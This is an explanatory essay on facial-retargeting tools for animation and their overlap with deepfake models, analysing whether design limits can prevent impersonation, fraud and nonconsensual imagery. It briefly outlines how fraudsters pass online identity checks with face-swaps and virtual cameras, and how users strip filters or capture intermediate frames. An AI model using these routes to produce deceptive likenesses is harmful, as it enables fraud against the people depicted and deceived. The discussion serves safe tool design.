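# Building face-animation tools that cannot be used for deepfake abuse: what interface limits can and cannot do

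## How facial retargeting works and how it can be abused

Facial retargeting is the transfer of one face's expressions to another face. In film and game production, an actor (the driver) supplies the expressions, and the target face belongs to a 3D character. Since 2017, neural networks have done something closely related with photographs and video, making a real person's face move like someone else's. The results are called deepfakes. The two techniques solve much the same problem, so a tool that saves animators weeks of work may also animate a person who never agreed to it. Whether a tool's design can prevent this misuse depends on how the technique works.

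### The animator's task

The face of a 3D character is a mesh, a surface of thousands of connected points. Nobody moves the points one by one. A modeller builds a rig, which is a set of controls that move many points together, and the animator works the controls. For realistic human-like characters in films, as Lewis, Anjyo and colleagues (2014), in *Practice and Theory of Blendshape Facial Models*, explain, the usual choice is a blendshape rig. The modeller sculpts the face at rest and then again in each expression the character needs. Subtracting the resting face from a sculpted expression leaves an offset, a list of how far each point has to travel. Any pose of the face is then a sum:

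face = neutral shape + (weight 1 × offset 1) + (weight 2 × offset 2) + …

Each weight is a slider on the animator's screen and normally runs from 0 to 1. For example, a rig might have two controls, "smile" and "jaw open". At rest, a point at the corner of the mouth sits 30 mm from the middle of the face, at height 0. A full smile moves it 6 mm outwards and 8 mm up, and a fully open jaw moves it 2 mm inwards and 10 mm down. With smile at 0.5 and jaw open at 0.2, the point lies 30 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 32.6 mm from the middle and 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 mm above its resting height. The software does the same calculation for every other point, which gives the character a half-smile with the jaw slightly open.

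Real rigs are much larger. Gollum's, in the *Lord of the Rings* films, had 675 sculpted shapes, and a reasonably detailed model can take a skilled modeller up to a year. To animate by hand, an animator sets the sliders roughly every third frame, and the software fills in the frames between.

Retargeting should replace most of that handwork. A camera records the actor, tracking software estimates how the face moved, and the character's sliders move to match. If the actor's digital face and the character have the same controls with the same meanings, the weights can be copied directly from one to the other. The shapes behind the controls can still differ. Lewis and colleagues imagine a lizard whose mouth corners move backwards when it smiles, rather than up as a human's do.

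Retargeting is harder when the two rigs have different controls. If one rig has a single eyebrow slider and the other has four, the single setting does not determine how to set the four. An artist can pose both faces in a series of matching expressions and have a program fit a conversion from one rig's slider settings to the other's, but even a simple linear conversion needs at least as many matched poses as there are controls. Learned tools have the same problem. In *Audio2Rig*, Arcelin and Chaverou (2024) trained networks to set a character's sliders from recorded speech, using 9,471 frames of existing animation. The networks can animate a second character only if it has the same controls, and even then the animation loses some of that character's individual style.

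Running the formula backwards, from surface to sliders, is ambiguous because several slider combinations can produce almost the same surface. A tracker that only has to reproduce the actor may settle on an odd combination in which two shapes partly cancel. The result looks right on the actor's digital face, but the same settings can produce a grimace on the character, whose shapes are different. *Improving Facial Rig Semantics for Tracking and Retargeting* (Omens, Thurman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one rig framework to both faces and then retuning the tracker until its slider settings make sense to an animator. The paper, from a team at Stanford and Epic Games, still describes conversion between unlike rigs as difficult, and reports that expert animators spend a great deal of time cleaning up the output of even high-end trackers.

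Some recent methods do not use a rig. *PDB* (Cha, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. The first takes the actor's face as a 3D mesh, at rest and in an expression, and places a small set of control points. The second takes only the character's resting face and computes how strongly each control point should pull on each point of the surface. Multiplying the two results gives the character's new shape, even if the two meshes have quite different structures. The output is a moved surface, so an animator who wants to adjust it with sliders still has to find the slider settings.

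### How a deepfake model separates identity from expression

Like facial retargeting, deepfake models are designed to keep an expression and discard the rest of the face it came from, but they work on pictures. The survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes face reenactment from face swapping. In reenactment, a picture of the chosen person moves with the driver's expression and head pose. In swapping, the chosen person's face replaces the driver's in the driver's own footage and takes on the driver's expressions, while the body, hair and room stay the same.

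The original model came from a Reddit user who called himself "Deepfakes", according to *DFGC 2022* (2022), a paper on a deepfake competition. It has an encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, networks that rebuild a picture from such a list. Suppose the driver is Anna and the target face is Ben's. During training, the encoder processes pictures of both people, but each decoder rebuilds pictures of only one of them. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains that this works because the shared encoder learns what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns what is specific to its own face. After training, the user sends a frame of Anna through the encoder and then through Ben's decoder. The result is Ben with Anna's expression, because the list of numbers carries her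 expression and the decoder can produce only his face.

This design needs a separate training run for every new pair of faces. Later models avoid this by taking identity as an input. Some of the face swappers in Li and colleagues' survey run a photograph through a face-recognition network to get a numerical signature of the person, then feed that signature to a general-purpose generator. An early model could produce only the faces in its training set, so its owner could limit those faces by controlling the training. A model that takes identity as an input, however, will accept any face, and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) need not contain anything specific to the person whose face it animates.

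*Loki* (Navard and Lim, 2026) animates a still picture from a clip of a driver, using a method close to the animator's own formula. It describes a head as an average shape plus separate offsets for identity, pose and expression, with 150 numbers for identity and 65 for expression. The program takes the identity numbers from the still picture and the pose and expression numbers from the driver. It draws the combined head as a map that records, for each pixel, which point of the face is visible there and how far the expression has moved it. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps, then generates an image of the person in the still picture that follows the map.

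Navard and Lim trained the system on 10,649 short clips, totaling less than two hours of video, while one leading rival used about 2,500 hours. They needed no examples of one person's expression on another's face, because the expression and appearance always came from the same person during training. The model transfers expressions between people only when someone uses it after training. Cha and colleagues train their 3D method in the same way. At this level, the animator's tool and the deepfake tool differ mainly in the final image they produce.

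Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to live face animation. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) animates one portrait live at 15.82 frames a second, with a delay of about a quarter of a second, on one data-centre graphics processor. The earlier diffusion systems in the paper's comparison had delays of roughly 7 to 15 seconds. The model does badly on cartoon characters and animals, which animators are likely to need, because its training pictures were mostly of people. *LiveAnimate* (2026) animates the whole body live from a single picture, at 19.63 frames a second on two such processors.

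The output can also be a 3D model rather than flat video. *FiCA* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the South Korean university POSTECH, turns one casual portrait photograph into a photorealistic 3D head within about five seconds, and the head can then take on expressions in real time. A tool that handles only 3D heads may therefore still be handling a real person's likeness.

### The Munich prototype

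In *Generative 3D Animation Pipelines*, Girbig, Ou and Rothe (2022) of LMU Munich proposed using a deepfake model to work around incompatible facial rigs. Their pipeline starts from an ordinary video of an actor and a rigged 3D character. The deepfake model takes a rendered image of the character at rest and produces a synthesised video in which the character makes the actor's expressions. This video shows the desired animation only in 2D, so a second network predicts the positions and rotations of the character's controls that would make the rendered 3D face match it as closely as possible. The actor's face never has to correspond to the rig, because the comparison is between two images of the same character. The tool also registers different facial rigs automatically.

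Omens and colleagues describe an earlier system, published in 2021 by Moser and others, that also translated an image of the performer into an image of the target and read the controls from that. The Munich paper added a discussion of misuse, with several proposed safeguards, and the views of people who might use such a tool.

Girbig and colleagues interviewed 10 professional 3D animators about their prototype. On average, the animators thought it would save more than half the time spent on 3D facial animation, and all of them thought it could greatly improve the way they work. These estimates are weak evidence of actual time savings, because the animators were guessing about their own future work and the team did not time animators with and without the tool. The interviews do show that the animators saw a use for the method and were not put off by the word "deepfake", though the researchers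 had half expected them to be.

The team also left the deepfake model, the most sensitive part, out of the prototype. A separate program had to synthesise the video, and the prototype then turned its pictures into control settings. That program could put an expression on anybody's face, subject to any limits its makers had set.

*Deep Learning-Based Facial Retargeting Using Local Patches* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the two-stage method works, because it reports measurements from a system with both stages. The system cuts the face into patches around the eyes and mouth, so that a cartoon character's huge eyes can line up with an actor's ordinary ones. Each patch has a shared encoder and two decoders, as in the original deepfake, and another network estimates the character's animation settings from the repainted patches. Training took 774 minutes on one consumer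 graphics card, and a finished model needs about 24 milliseconds per frame.

To have a correct result to compare against, the team transferred expressions between two cartoon characters that share the same animation. The average error was lower than that of two earlier methods in both directions, though only slightly lower than the better of the two. When the source character closed its eyes, the target's eyes did not close completely, and head turns and nods did not transfer. The method also cannot handle an elephant's trunk. The team measured accuracy, but the time saved remains unmeasured here too. The method ran on five stylised characters and one realistic digital human, so the mechanism itself does not limit it to fictional characters.

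### The abuses

Impersonation for fraud is the abuse with the clearest commercial motive. Banks that open accounts online commonly ask applicants for an identity document and a live picture or short video of themselves. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), criminals get past this check by obtaining a stolen or forged document, using a face-swapping tool to produce a face that matches it, and submitting the result through software that takes the place of the device's camera. Criminals can similarly impersonate executives to persuade staff to transfer money.

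The study covered 17 face-swapping tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five offered genuine real-time swapping, and three of those could send their output straight to a virtual camera. About 11 of the 17 were meant for memes, parody, streaming and similar uses, and four more for professional work such as visual effects. The study relied on the tools' own websites and documentation and did not test them directly, so it may overstate what some of them can do. It also predates live systems such as PersonaLive. Still, it suggests that fraudsters largely use software that others made for creative purposes.

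People have used these tools to make sexual imagery of real people from early on. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) reports that the 2017 model was used to put celebrities' faces on the performers in pornographic videos. That model had to be trained on footage of both people, and there is plenty of footage of celebrities. Current models need only one photograph, so almost anyone with a picture online could become a victim.

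The third concern is false political speech, in which a video appears to show an official or candidate saying something they never said. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can spot synthetic clips of a single person speaking in public. Their volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and recognised 52.6% of the fakes. For one generator that starts from a real photograph, they recognised 25.2% of the fakes, hardly more than the 24.0% of real clips they wrongly called fake.

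These clips came from general video generators working from a text prompt or a first frame, without a driving video. Clips from tools that transfer expressions fooled people less often. The same volunteers identified clips made with LivePortrait, a 2024 program that animates a portrait from a driving video, as fake 94% of the time in one older collection and 77% in another. The experiment measures how convincing the fakes are, not how many incidents of abuse occur. Longer clips with sound might also give viewers more clues.

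Fraud, sexual imagery of real people and false speech all depend on a convincing likeness of a real person, but misusing a fictional character takes only a rig and a set of control values that move it well, which are the same things an animator needs. Girbig and colleagues raise this risk about their own tool. Anyone who obtains a rigged character could animate it without the owner's permission, put a character from a children's programme into a horror film to frighten its audience, or make pornography with it.

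## What it takes for an interface to rule out a misuse

Girbig and colleagues wanted the tool's design to protect real people's faces, and they first distinguished direct from indirect use of the deepfake model. In direct use, animators make the synthesised video themselves, so they can choose any driver and target face. In indirect use, the retargeting tool contains the model, generates the video internally and returns only the finished animation. The Munich prototype did not include the model, so it still depended on direct use.

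Sealing the model inside a pipeline keeps it away from what the paper calls "the average user", but other users may still reach it. The program has to produce the video at some point, and anyone who finds the temporary folder holding the frames has the same frames as someone who runs the model directly. The paper also recommends making the tool modular, so that users can swap in a newer deepfake model as the technology improves. That would undo the sealing, because the new model may not have the original's limits. Whether a misuse is impossible therefore depends on who the user is and what they can open, copy or replace.

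### A definition

A tool rules out a misuse for a stated class of users if no sequence of actions available to them leads to a harmful output, even after editing in ordinary software. Editing has to count because users can alter the files a tool produces. For example, if a tool prints a warning along the bottom of every video, users can crop it out.

This is a condition on what a user can reach. Let R(u) be the set of all files that a user of class u can produce with the tool and ordinary editing software, using them in any order and as often as they like. Let H be the set of harmful files. The tool rules out the misuse for that class if the two sets have nothing in common:

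R(u) ∩ H = ∅

Taken literally, no tool could pass, because an image editor lets its user set every pixel by hand and so reach any picture at all. The description of the user therefore has to include a budget of skill and time, such as an evening's work by someone with no training in visual effects. Even then, some crude fakes will be within reach without the tool. If R₀(u) is the set of files the same person could make on the same budget with editing software alone, a fairer condition is

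R(u) ∩ H ⊆ R₀(u)

In words, the tool adds no harmful file to those the user could already make. R₀(u) has to leave out rival deepfake programs. Otherwise a tool with no limits would pass just because someone else offers the same thing.

Harmless parts can combine into something harmful. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call this the composition problem. They describe it for pieces of research, but it also applies to files. A list of slider settings is harmless, and a realistic 3D model of a politician usually is too, but rendering the model with those settings may produce a fake speech. One such route is enough to break the condition. Failing to find a route in testing does not prove that none exists. That requires accounting for every output path, so the claim is much easier to defend for a tool with few functions.

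A retargeting tool might have a sealed deepfake model, a filter that rejects photographs of real people, and slider settings as its only export. A casual user works through the menus, so R(u) contains the slider settings and whatever the preview window displays, since anyone can record a screen. A user who can change the code can delete the filter and save the internal video, so R(u) grows to everything the model can generate from any face. A user who holds the weights can also train the model further, so R(u) is no longer limited to what the original model could generate. If the provider keeps the whole tool on its own servers, even an expert programmer has only the casual user's options, unless they break in.

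Ovadya and Whittlestone sort hazards along similar lines. Finished software that anyone can misuse mostly helps people who have little technical skill or only a weak motive, such as deceiving others for fun. Published models, training data and code help those who have some skill but no research team. They also ask how hard it is to overcome any limit in a product. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues report that one member of a deepfake project said of such a limit that somebody could just "rip it out again", while another thought restrictions would still stop many people. These views are compatible because they concern different users.

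### Removing a danger and guarding against it

Chemical engineers have argued for decades about whether to design a danger away or contain it. In 1974 a leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, led to one of the worst vapour cloud explosions up to that time. The engineer Trevor Kletz spent much of his later career arguing that plants should hold less dangerous material instead of adding more protective equipment. He summarized this as "What you don't have, can't leak." Kletz recalls in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the toxic gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 came from a chemical that was convenient but not essential to store. Many companies drastically reduced their stocks of such chemicals afterwards.

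Dennis Hendershot's 2012 introduction to the subject for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) divides safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural ones. In fire protection, instructions to staff are procedural. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive because it works without anyone's help, but Kletz points out that it can fall off or be left off after maintenance. Using a material that does not burn is inherent. By Hendershot's definition, nobody can defeat an inherent measure without changing the process itself.

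The measures a face-animation tool's maker can take differ in much the same way. The table shows how well each measure works against each of the three kinds of user when the tool is downloadable.

| Measure | Example | Casual user | User who can change the code | User who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface limit | The tool has no function that returns a picture | Blocked | Blocked only if no step inside the tool makes a picture | Blocked only if the model does not generate pictures |
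| Filter | A separate check rejects photographs of real people | Blocked, apart from errors | Can remove the check | Can run the model without the check |
| Trained refusal | The model returns a black image when the target face is real | Blocked, apart from errors | Blocked, apart from errors | Can retrain the model |
| Deterrent | The tool keeps a log or hides a watermark in the output | Free to act, at some risk | Can switch it off | Can avoid it |
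| Usage policy | The licence forbids impersonation | Free to act, at some risk | Free to act, at some risk | Free to act, at some risk |

The black image is one of Girbig and colleagues' proposals. They also suggest a filter that shuts the program down, but acknowledge that users might disconnect it, much as Kletz's maintenance crew takes off the insulation. Filters and trained refusals also depend on classifications that are sometimes wrong. If a filter accepts one forbidden picture in 100 and its errors are independent, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Such a filter may still prevent much abuse, but it does not meet the definition.

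A usage policy does not change what a user can do with a tool. The developers of Faceswap, an open-source deepfake program, wrote that deepfakes are not for changing faces without consent, in a statement reproduced in Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*. In the same statement, they wrote that they are troubled that people have used Faceswap unethically.

Hendershot adds two qualifications that also apply here. A process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. The dangerous property is also sometimes the useful one, as with petrol, which has to burn. A program that makes convincing video of a chosen person has the same difficulty, because its customers want a convincing likeness. An animator, however, wants slider settings, and the synthesised video in the Munich pipeline is only an intermediate,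 like the chemical stored at Bhopal. Girbig and colleagues therefore suggest having the model generate height maps (images that record the relief of a surface) or lists of how far each point moves, so that the tool never creates a synthesised video. Of their proposals, this comes closest to what Kletz meant.

### Users who work around the limit

Kletz was mainly concerned with leaks and mistakes rather than with fraudsters who look for gaps on purpose. Much of the theory of product design also assumes a well-meaning user. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) describes forcing functions, constraints that prevent the next step if an earlier one has failed. For example, a car does not start without its key, and a microwave oven loses power when its door opens. Lockton, in *Eight design patterns for errorproofing*, describes this approach as treating any departure from the designer's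 intended route as an error.

Even well-meaning people defeat forcing functions that annoy them. Train drivers and other operators have to hold down a dead man's switch, which stops the machine if they collapse, and some of them tied it down or put a weight on it. Designers responded with switches that require medium pressure, repeated presses, or answers to questions. Norman concludes that the designer has to keep the nuisance small. If a face-animation tool has a filter that keeps rejecting legitimate characters, honest animators have a reason to look for a modified copy without it, and once that copy circulates, dishonest users can get it too.

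In a similar example from *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), the sociologist Bruno Latour imagines his car with an ignition linked to a sensor in the seat belt, so that it cannot start until the driver has buckled up. Irritated, the driver has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. Engineers then design a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes, so the driver can avoid it only by driving with the door open. This limit is harder to remove because it depends on closing the door, which the driver needs to do anyway, whereas the sensor was an extra part that a mechanic could detach.

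Latour borrows the word "prescription" from Madeleine Akrich for the behaviour that a device imposes on its users. A prescription can suit some people better than others. In Latour's example of a door with a strong spring, regulars learn to pass through quickly and at a distance from one another, while newcomers get bloody noses. Similarly, a face tool that rejects all realistic faces would suit an animator of cartoon animals but obstruct a studio making a digital double of a consenting actor.

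These built-in rules are a form of regulation, and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig drew attention to who writes them. The internet's basic protocols move data without identifying the sender or the content, which makes online behaviour hard for governments to control. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) argues that this lack of identification is a design choice that other software can reverse. A website could ask visitors to prove that they are adults, and the proof could reveal only that fact or also their name, address and profession. Programmers would make that choice, with or without public involvement. The maker of a tool that requires proof of consent before it animates a face must also decide how much the proof should disclose, and whether anyone may use the tool to mock a politician.

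James Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) disputes Lessig's treatment of software as a kind of physical architecture and identifies features that distinguish it. Software prevents the forbidden act, where a law would punish it afterwards, and this is why interface limits are attractive. Software also applies its rule automatically, with no further human judgement. That is a serious drawback wherever the rule has exceptions, because no one is there to hear the user's explanation.

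In a 2019 article for MIT Technology Review, *Making deepfake tools doesn't have to be irresponsible. Here's how*, Aviv Ovadya argued for applying such limits to deepfake tools. He held that developers can act against misuse, and recommended either vetting customers or constraining what the tool can make, for instance by allowing only a few pre-chosen faces or voices. For general tools, he listed further measures, including visible disclosures, hidden watermarks, usage logs, contracts, and checks on consent. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird, for example, required users to speak particular phrases before it would model their voice.

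Only some of these proposals shrink R(u). A fixed set of faces shrinks it for everybody, and a consent check shrinks it to the extent that the check works. Vetting changes who the users are but not R(u). Watermarks, logs and contracts change neither, but they make misuse riskier for the user. Ovadya did not expect any single measure to be enough. He thought many bad actors would lack the skill to get around the measures, but that in many cases the whole effort might gain only a little more time.

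### Four premises

To conclude that a face-animation tool is safe by design, one has to accept four premises:

1. The file alone is enough to recognise a misuse.
2. The tool can exclude the files concerned.
3. Users cannot remove the limit.
4. Blocked users do not get the same result elsewhere.

The first three premises support the claim that this tool cannot be used for the misuse by whichever class of user the third premise holds for, but the claim that harm falls also needs the fourth. Suppose a limit blocks 100 would-be abusers and 70 of them switch to another program that works equally well. The tool has fully met its specification, but it has prevented at most 30 cases of abuse.

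The fourth premise therefore holds only to a degree, which changes over time. Ovadya and Whittlestone observed in 2019 that Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and they thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. They also warned of an "access ratchet", meaning that easy access to a technology, once given, is generally impossible to withdraw. The World Economic Forum's list of 17 face-swapping tools suggests that access has since widened considerably.

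The second premise depends on engineering and the third largely on how the maker distributes the tool, so better work can strengthen both. The first, however, depends on the nature of the misuse. If one person can misuse a file and another can use an identical file legitimately, no improvement in the software will distinguish them by inspecting the file.

### One clip, three uses

A 20-second clip in which a well-known businesswoman appears to recommend an investment fund could have very different uses. She might have licensed her face to the fund and approved the script, so that the fund can show the clip as an advertisement. A comedy programme might play it in a sketch about celebrity endorsements, after the presenter has told the audience that it is fake. A fraudster might send it to pensioners with a link to a payment page. The file is identical in all three cases, since even the comedy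 programme's label is in the presenter's introduction rather than in the clip.

A rule that depends only on the file has to treat all three uses alike. It must either block the clip, which also prevents the advertisement and the sketch, or allow it, which also permits the fraud. Harm here depends on both the file and its context, so there is no natural set H of harmful files. The designer could define H as every file that would be harmful in at least one context, but H would then include almost any convincing clip of a real person speaking.

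Giving the tool more information at the point of production helps somewhat. If it required proof of the businesswoman's consent, it could make the advertisement and decline both the satire and the fraud. But satirists can hardly depend on their targets for permission, and the fraudster could still download the published advertisement and send it on without opening the tool.

In *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Tobias Flattery divides the life of a deepfake into production, distribution and viewing. He defines dishonesty as intentionally distorting the facts, as one understands them, to people one can reasonably expect to be in the audience. In his example, Doug fabricates a video of a politician laughing at racist jokes and posts it. Hank believes it and shares it. Only Doug has been dishonest, although Hank's post also misleads people. The difference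 is what each of them believes when he posts the video, but a limit in the tool acts earlier, during production.

Flattery's analysis also makes the advertisement look less innocent, since viewers may take it for a genuine recording, and the businesswoman's consent does not change that. Labels are of limited help, because many viewers never see a notice in the closing credits, and film-makers will seldom accept one that stays on screen. He adds that a dishonest use is not always wrong. Still, if people can disagree about whether the licensed advertisement is a misuse, a designer cannot simply rely on a classifier to recognise misuse.

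*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for their newsletter, makes the general form of this argument. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a malicious link. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the criminal doesn't need to show to the language model that writes the email. A model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are existing examples.

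They allow for exceptions. They think models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally made another exception for sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model lacks information about whether the person consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a reasonable choice for a developer, because it burdens legitimate users much less than a refusal to write emails would.

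Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ over how often it makes sense to act without knowing the context, and that depends on costs. Let p be the share of outputs of some type that people use harmfully, L the average harm of such a use, and B the average benefit of a legitimate one. If the blocked users have no substitute, excluding the whole type does more good than harm when

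p × L > (1 − p) × B

If one clip in 100 is used for fraud, for example, p is 0.01, and excluding all clips of that kind is worthwhile only if the average fraudulent clip does more than 99 times as much harm as the average honest clip does good. For sexual images of children, B is zero, so the condition holds however small p is. For emails, B is large and p is presumably tiny. Sexual imagery of identifiable adults falls between these two cases, and a maker of animation software who excludes it gives up little that most customers want.

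This makes misuse easier to rule out in a narrow tool than in a general model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on general models, which considers dangers beyond any one application, with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car for the particular roads and speed limits it will meet. The makers of a retargeting tool similarly know what their customers are trying to do. If those customers want slider settings for fictional characters, the makers can block photographic video of everyone, even for harmless advertisements, without having to detect fraud, and most customers will lose nothing. A studio animating a consenting actor's digital double would lose something, and whether the exclusion is acceptable will largely depend on how many such customers the tool has. Withholding video does not protect fictional characters,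 because abusing them takes only the slider settings that the tool exists to supply.

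## Returning animation controls instead of pictures

The least revealing output that is still useful to an animator is a file of slider settings. ARKit, Apple's face-tracking software for phones, produces such settings live. Apple's *blendShapes* reference page describes them as named coefficients for the movement of specific facial features. Ready Player Me's *Apple ARKit*, a guide for people who build game avatars, lists 52 compatible controls, such as jawOpen, eyeBlinkLeft and mouthSmileRight. A retargeting tool that returns only these values gives the animator the whole performance without producing a picture.

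### What the numbers leave out

At 30 frames a second, 52 values come to 1,560 numbers a second. Full-HD video at the same frame rate, with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and three colour values per pixel, comes to about 187 million, nearly 120,000 times as many. The alternatives that Girbig and colleagues suggested, lists of point movements and height maps, fall between the two. The row for point movements is based on the 29,835 points in the realistic digital human that Choi and colleagues tested.

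| Output at 30 frames a second | Numbers per second | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 52 slider settings | 1,560 | Shape and colour of the face |
| Offsets of 29,835 points | 2,685,150 | Resting shape and colour |
| Full-HD height map | 62,208,000 | Colour |
| Full-HD colour video | 186,624,000 | Nothing |

A height map of a real person's face captures their likeness, and ordinary 3D software can light and colour it. Offsets are safer because they record only movement away from a resting face that the user has to supply. Methods for producing them are also more developed. Cha and colleagues' method already produces a moved surface without a rig, whereas Girbig and colleagues listed turning filmed expressions into depth maps as an open question.

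A small file can still be harmful. Engineers who work on video calls want to rebuild a realistic face from as few numbers as possible, and *Generative Models at the Frontier of Compression* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods. The sender transmits one ordinary picture of the speaker and then, for the following frames, only a few parameters that describe how the face moves. A generative model at the other end combines the picture and parameters into video. *Standardizing Generative Face Video Compression using Supplemental Enhancement Information* (2024) describes a message that carries such parameters alongside normal compressed pictures and specifies the network that generates the face. The message was by then in the working draft of a standard.

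Slider settings are safer than video because they contain no likeness, so anyone who wants one has to get it from somewhere else.

### Sealing a video made midway

A tool that exports only slider settings can still generate a video as an intermediate step, as the Munich pipeline does. The limit then works only if no output path lets users export that video. Animation software has many output paths because animators constantly need to save and share pictures of their work.

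Autodesk's Maya, a popular 3D animation program, has capture and playback features that are useful and normally harmless. But if a retargeting plug-in displays its synthesised video in Maya's viewport (the window that shows the scene), any user can save that video with the standard "playblast" command. Autodesk's *To playblast animation* explains that the command grabs the viewport at each frame and assembles the grabs into a movie. According to an older manual page, Autodesk's *Playblast Options*, the files go to a temporary directory by default, and the user can choose whether Maya deletes them at the end of the session. Autodesk also documents that Maya can draw the frames to an off-screen buffer, so a script can run the command with the window minimised. Autodesk (2026) describes another feature that plays cached media from neighbouring shots in the viewport.

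The maker therefore has to keep the synthesised frames out of reach of these functions:

- The preview should show the 3D character with the estimated settings applied, which the animator could render anyway.
- The frames should pass between the networks in memory, with no copy in a cache, temporary folder, log or crash report.
- The exporter should write control values and have no option for images.
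- Scripts and plug-ins should get a single call that takes a performance and returns settings, because separate calls for the two networks would expose the video between them.

Blocking screen capture is a poor substitute for keeping the frames off the screen. Windows lets a program exclude its window from capture, but Microsoft warns that this doesn't guarantee protection, since someone could, for example, photograph the screen.

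These precautions stop a casual user, but a programmer can still inspect the memory of a program that runs on their own computer. It helps if the pictures in that memory are of little use to them. In Choi and colleagues' system, these are 128 × 128 pixel images, three or five for each character, showing areas such as an eye or the lips. The finished system also needs only the decoders that draw the character, so its maker can leave out the ones that draw the human performer, which are needed only for training.

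One of the team's tests shows why that omission is worthwhile. They transferred a performer's expressions to cartoon characters, rendered the result, and fed the renderings back through the encoder and the performer's decoders. The decoders produced patches of the performer's real face making the same movements, with hair and wrinkles slightly blurred. If the product included those decoders, a user could turn a cartoon animation into pictures of parts of a real face.

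### What animators lose

The intermediate pictures are useful for finding faults. When Choi and colleagues' characters failed to close their eyes completely, the team found the cause in the synthesised patches. The network had confused the performer's dark lashes with the black background behind the character's eyelids, so it drew a narrow gap, which the next network converted into slider settings. The team suggested adding eyelashes to the character. An animator with a sealed tool would see only that the eyes stay slightly open and would have to correct every blink by hand.

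Girbig and colleagues had two other uses for the synthesised video, as a visual reference for hand animation and as training material for other programs. A sealed tool rules out both. A slider for the intensity of the animation and controls for the deepfake model itself also came up in their interviews with animators. The slider is easy to keep, since it can scale the exported settings. Controls for the model would still work, but the animator would have to judge them by their effect on the 3D character. The researchers also proposed a feedback loop in which the animator corrects a pose and the program takes the correction into account. This could run on control settings alone.

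Controls are better than a video for changing the final animation, because a finished video has no animation curves to edit. Lance Thornton, a product management director at Autodesk who has worked as an animator, said in 2026 that "there should always be an option to switch to manual mode", in which the animator adjusts an animation curve by hand.

The maker can also skip the picture entirely, with some loss of accuracy. Moser, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised video-driven facial animation transfer for production*, trained an image-translation network that represents each face as a compact code, which means the same thing for the actor as for the character. A linear formula converts that code into animation settings, so the trained system can go from the actor's footage to the settings without drawing the character.

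Choi and colleagues tried both routes and preferred the pictures, which gave more accurate expressions. Pictures also made training easier, because the second network did not have to wait for the first to finish. Their evidence on accuracy is a visual comparison of examples rather than a measured error, so it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost without the pictures. A studio might accept that loss, especially if the alternative is a model that can draw faces.

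### Tools with no video to seal

Some animation tools need no picture because they start from sound. Arcelin and Chaverou's Audio2Rig converts a voice recording into a chart of its frequencies over time. One network turns the chart into a compact code, and another turns the code, together with the emotions the animator has chosen, into values for the controls. A third places the keys (the stored settings between which Maya interpolates) and sets how steeply each curve enters and leaves them. The animator can mix emotions, such as anger and surprise, while watching the rig move live. Audio2Rig outputs keys on the studio's own rig, which an animator can edit like any others.

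No network in this chain generates an image, so users cannot get one by deleting a check or searching the temporary folder. This protection still holds when the model is published. NVIDIA is releasing the models, development kit and training code of Audio2Face, which sends facial animation to characters in Maya and the Unreal game engine. Users can retrain it, but it will still output only motion. Autodesk has a similar tool for Maya called FaceAnimator, which generates facial animation from audio and can learn from any production rig, according to Creative Bloq's *Autodesk just unveiled AI tools that redefine animation at AU 2025* (2025).

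These tools cannot fully replace retargeting, though, because a voice recording reveals a lot about how the lips move and little about the eyebrows. Arcelin and Chaverou were satisfied with the animation of the mouth and tongue but less so with the upper face, where blinking in particular has a large random element. If a scene depends on an actor's raised eyebrow, someone still has to film it.

### When the motion reaches a realistic face

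The harder case is a user who exports slider settings from a perfectly sealed tool and loads them into a digital double of a politician. If the double's controls differ from the tool's, the user must convert the settings, which is ordinary studio work. Maya's MotionMaker, for example, generates body movement on standard characters, and users transfer it to their own with common retargeting software, according to Digital Production's *Maya 2027.2 trains MotionMaker* (2026).

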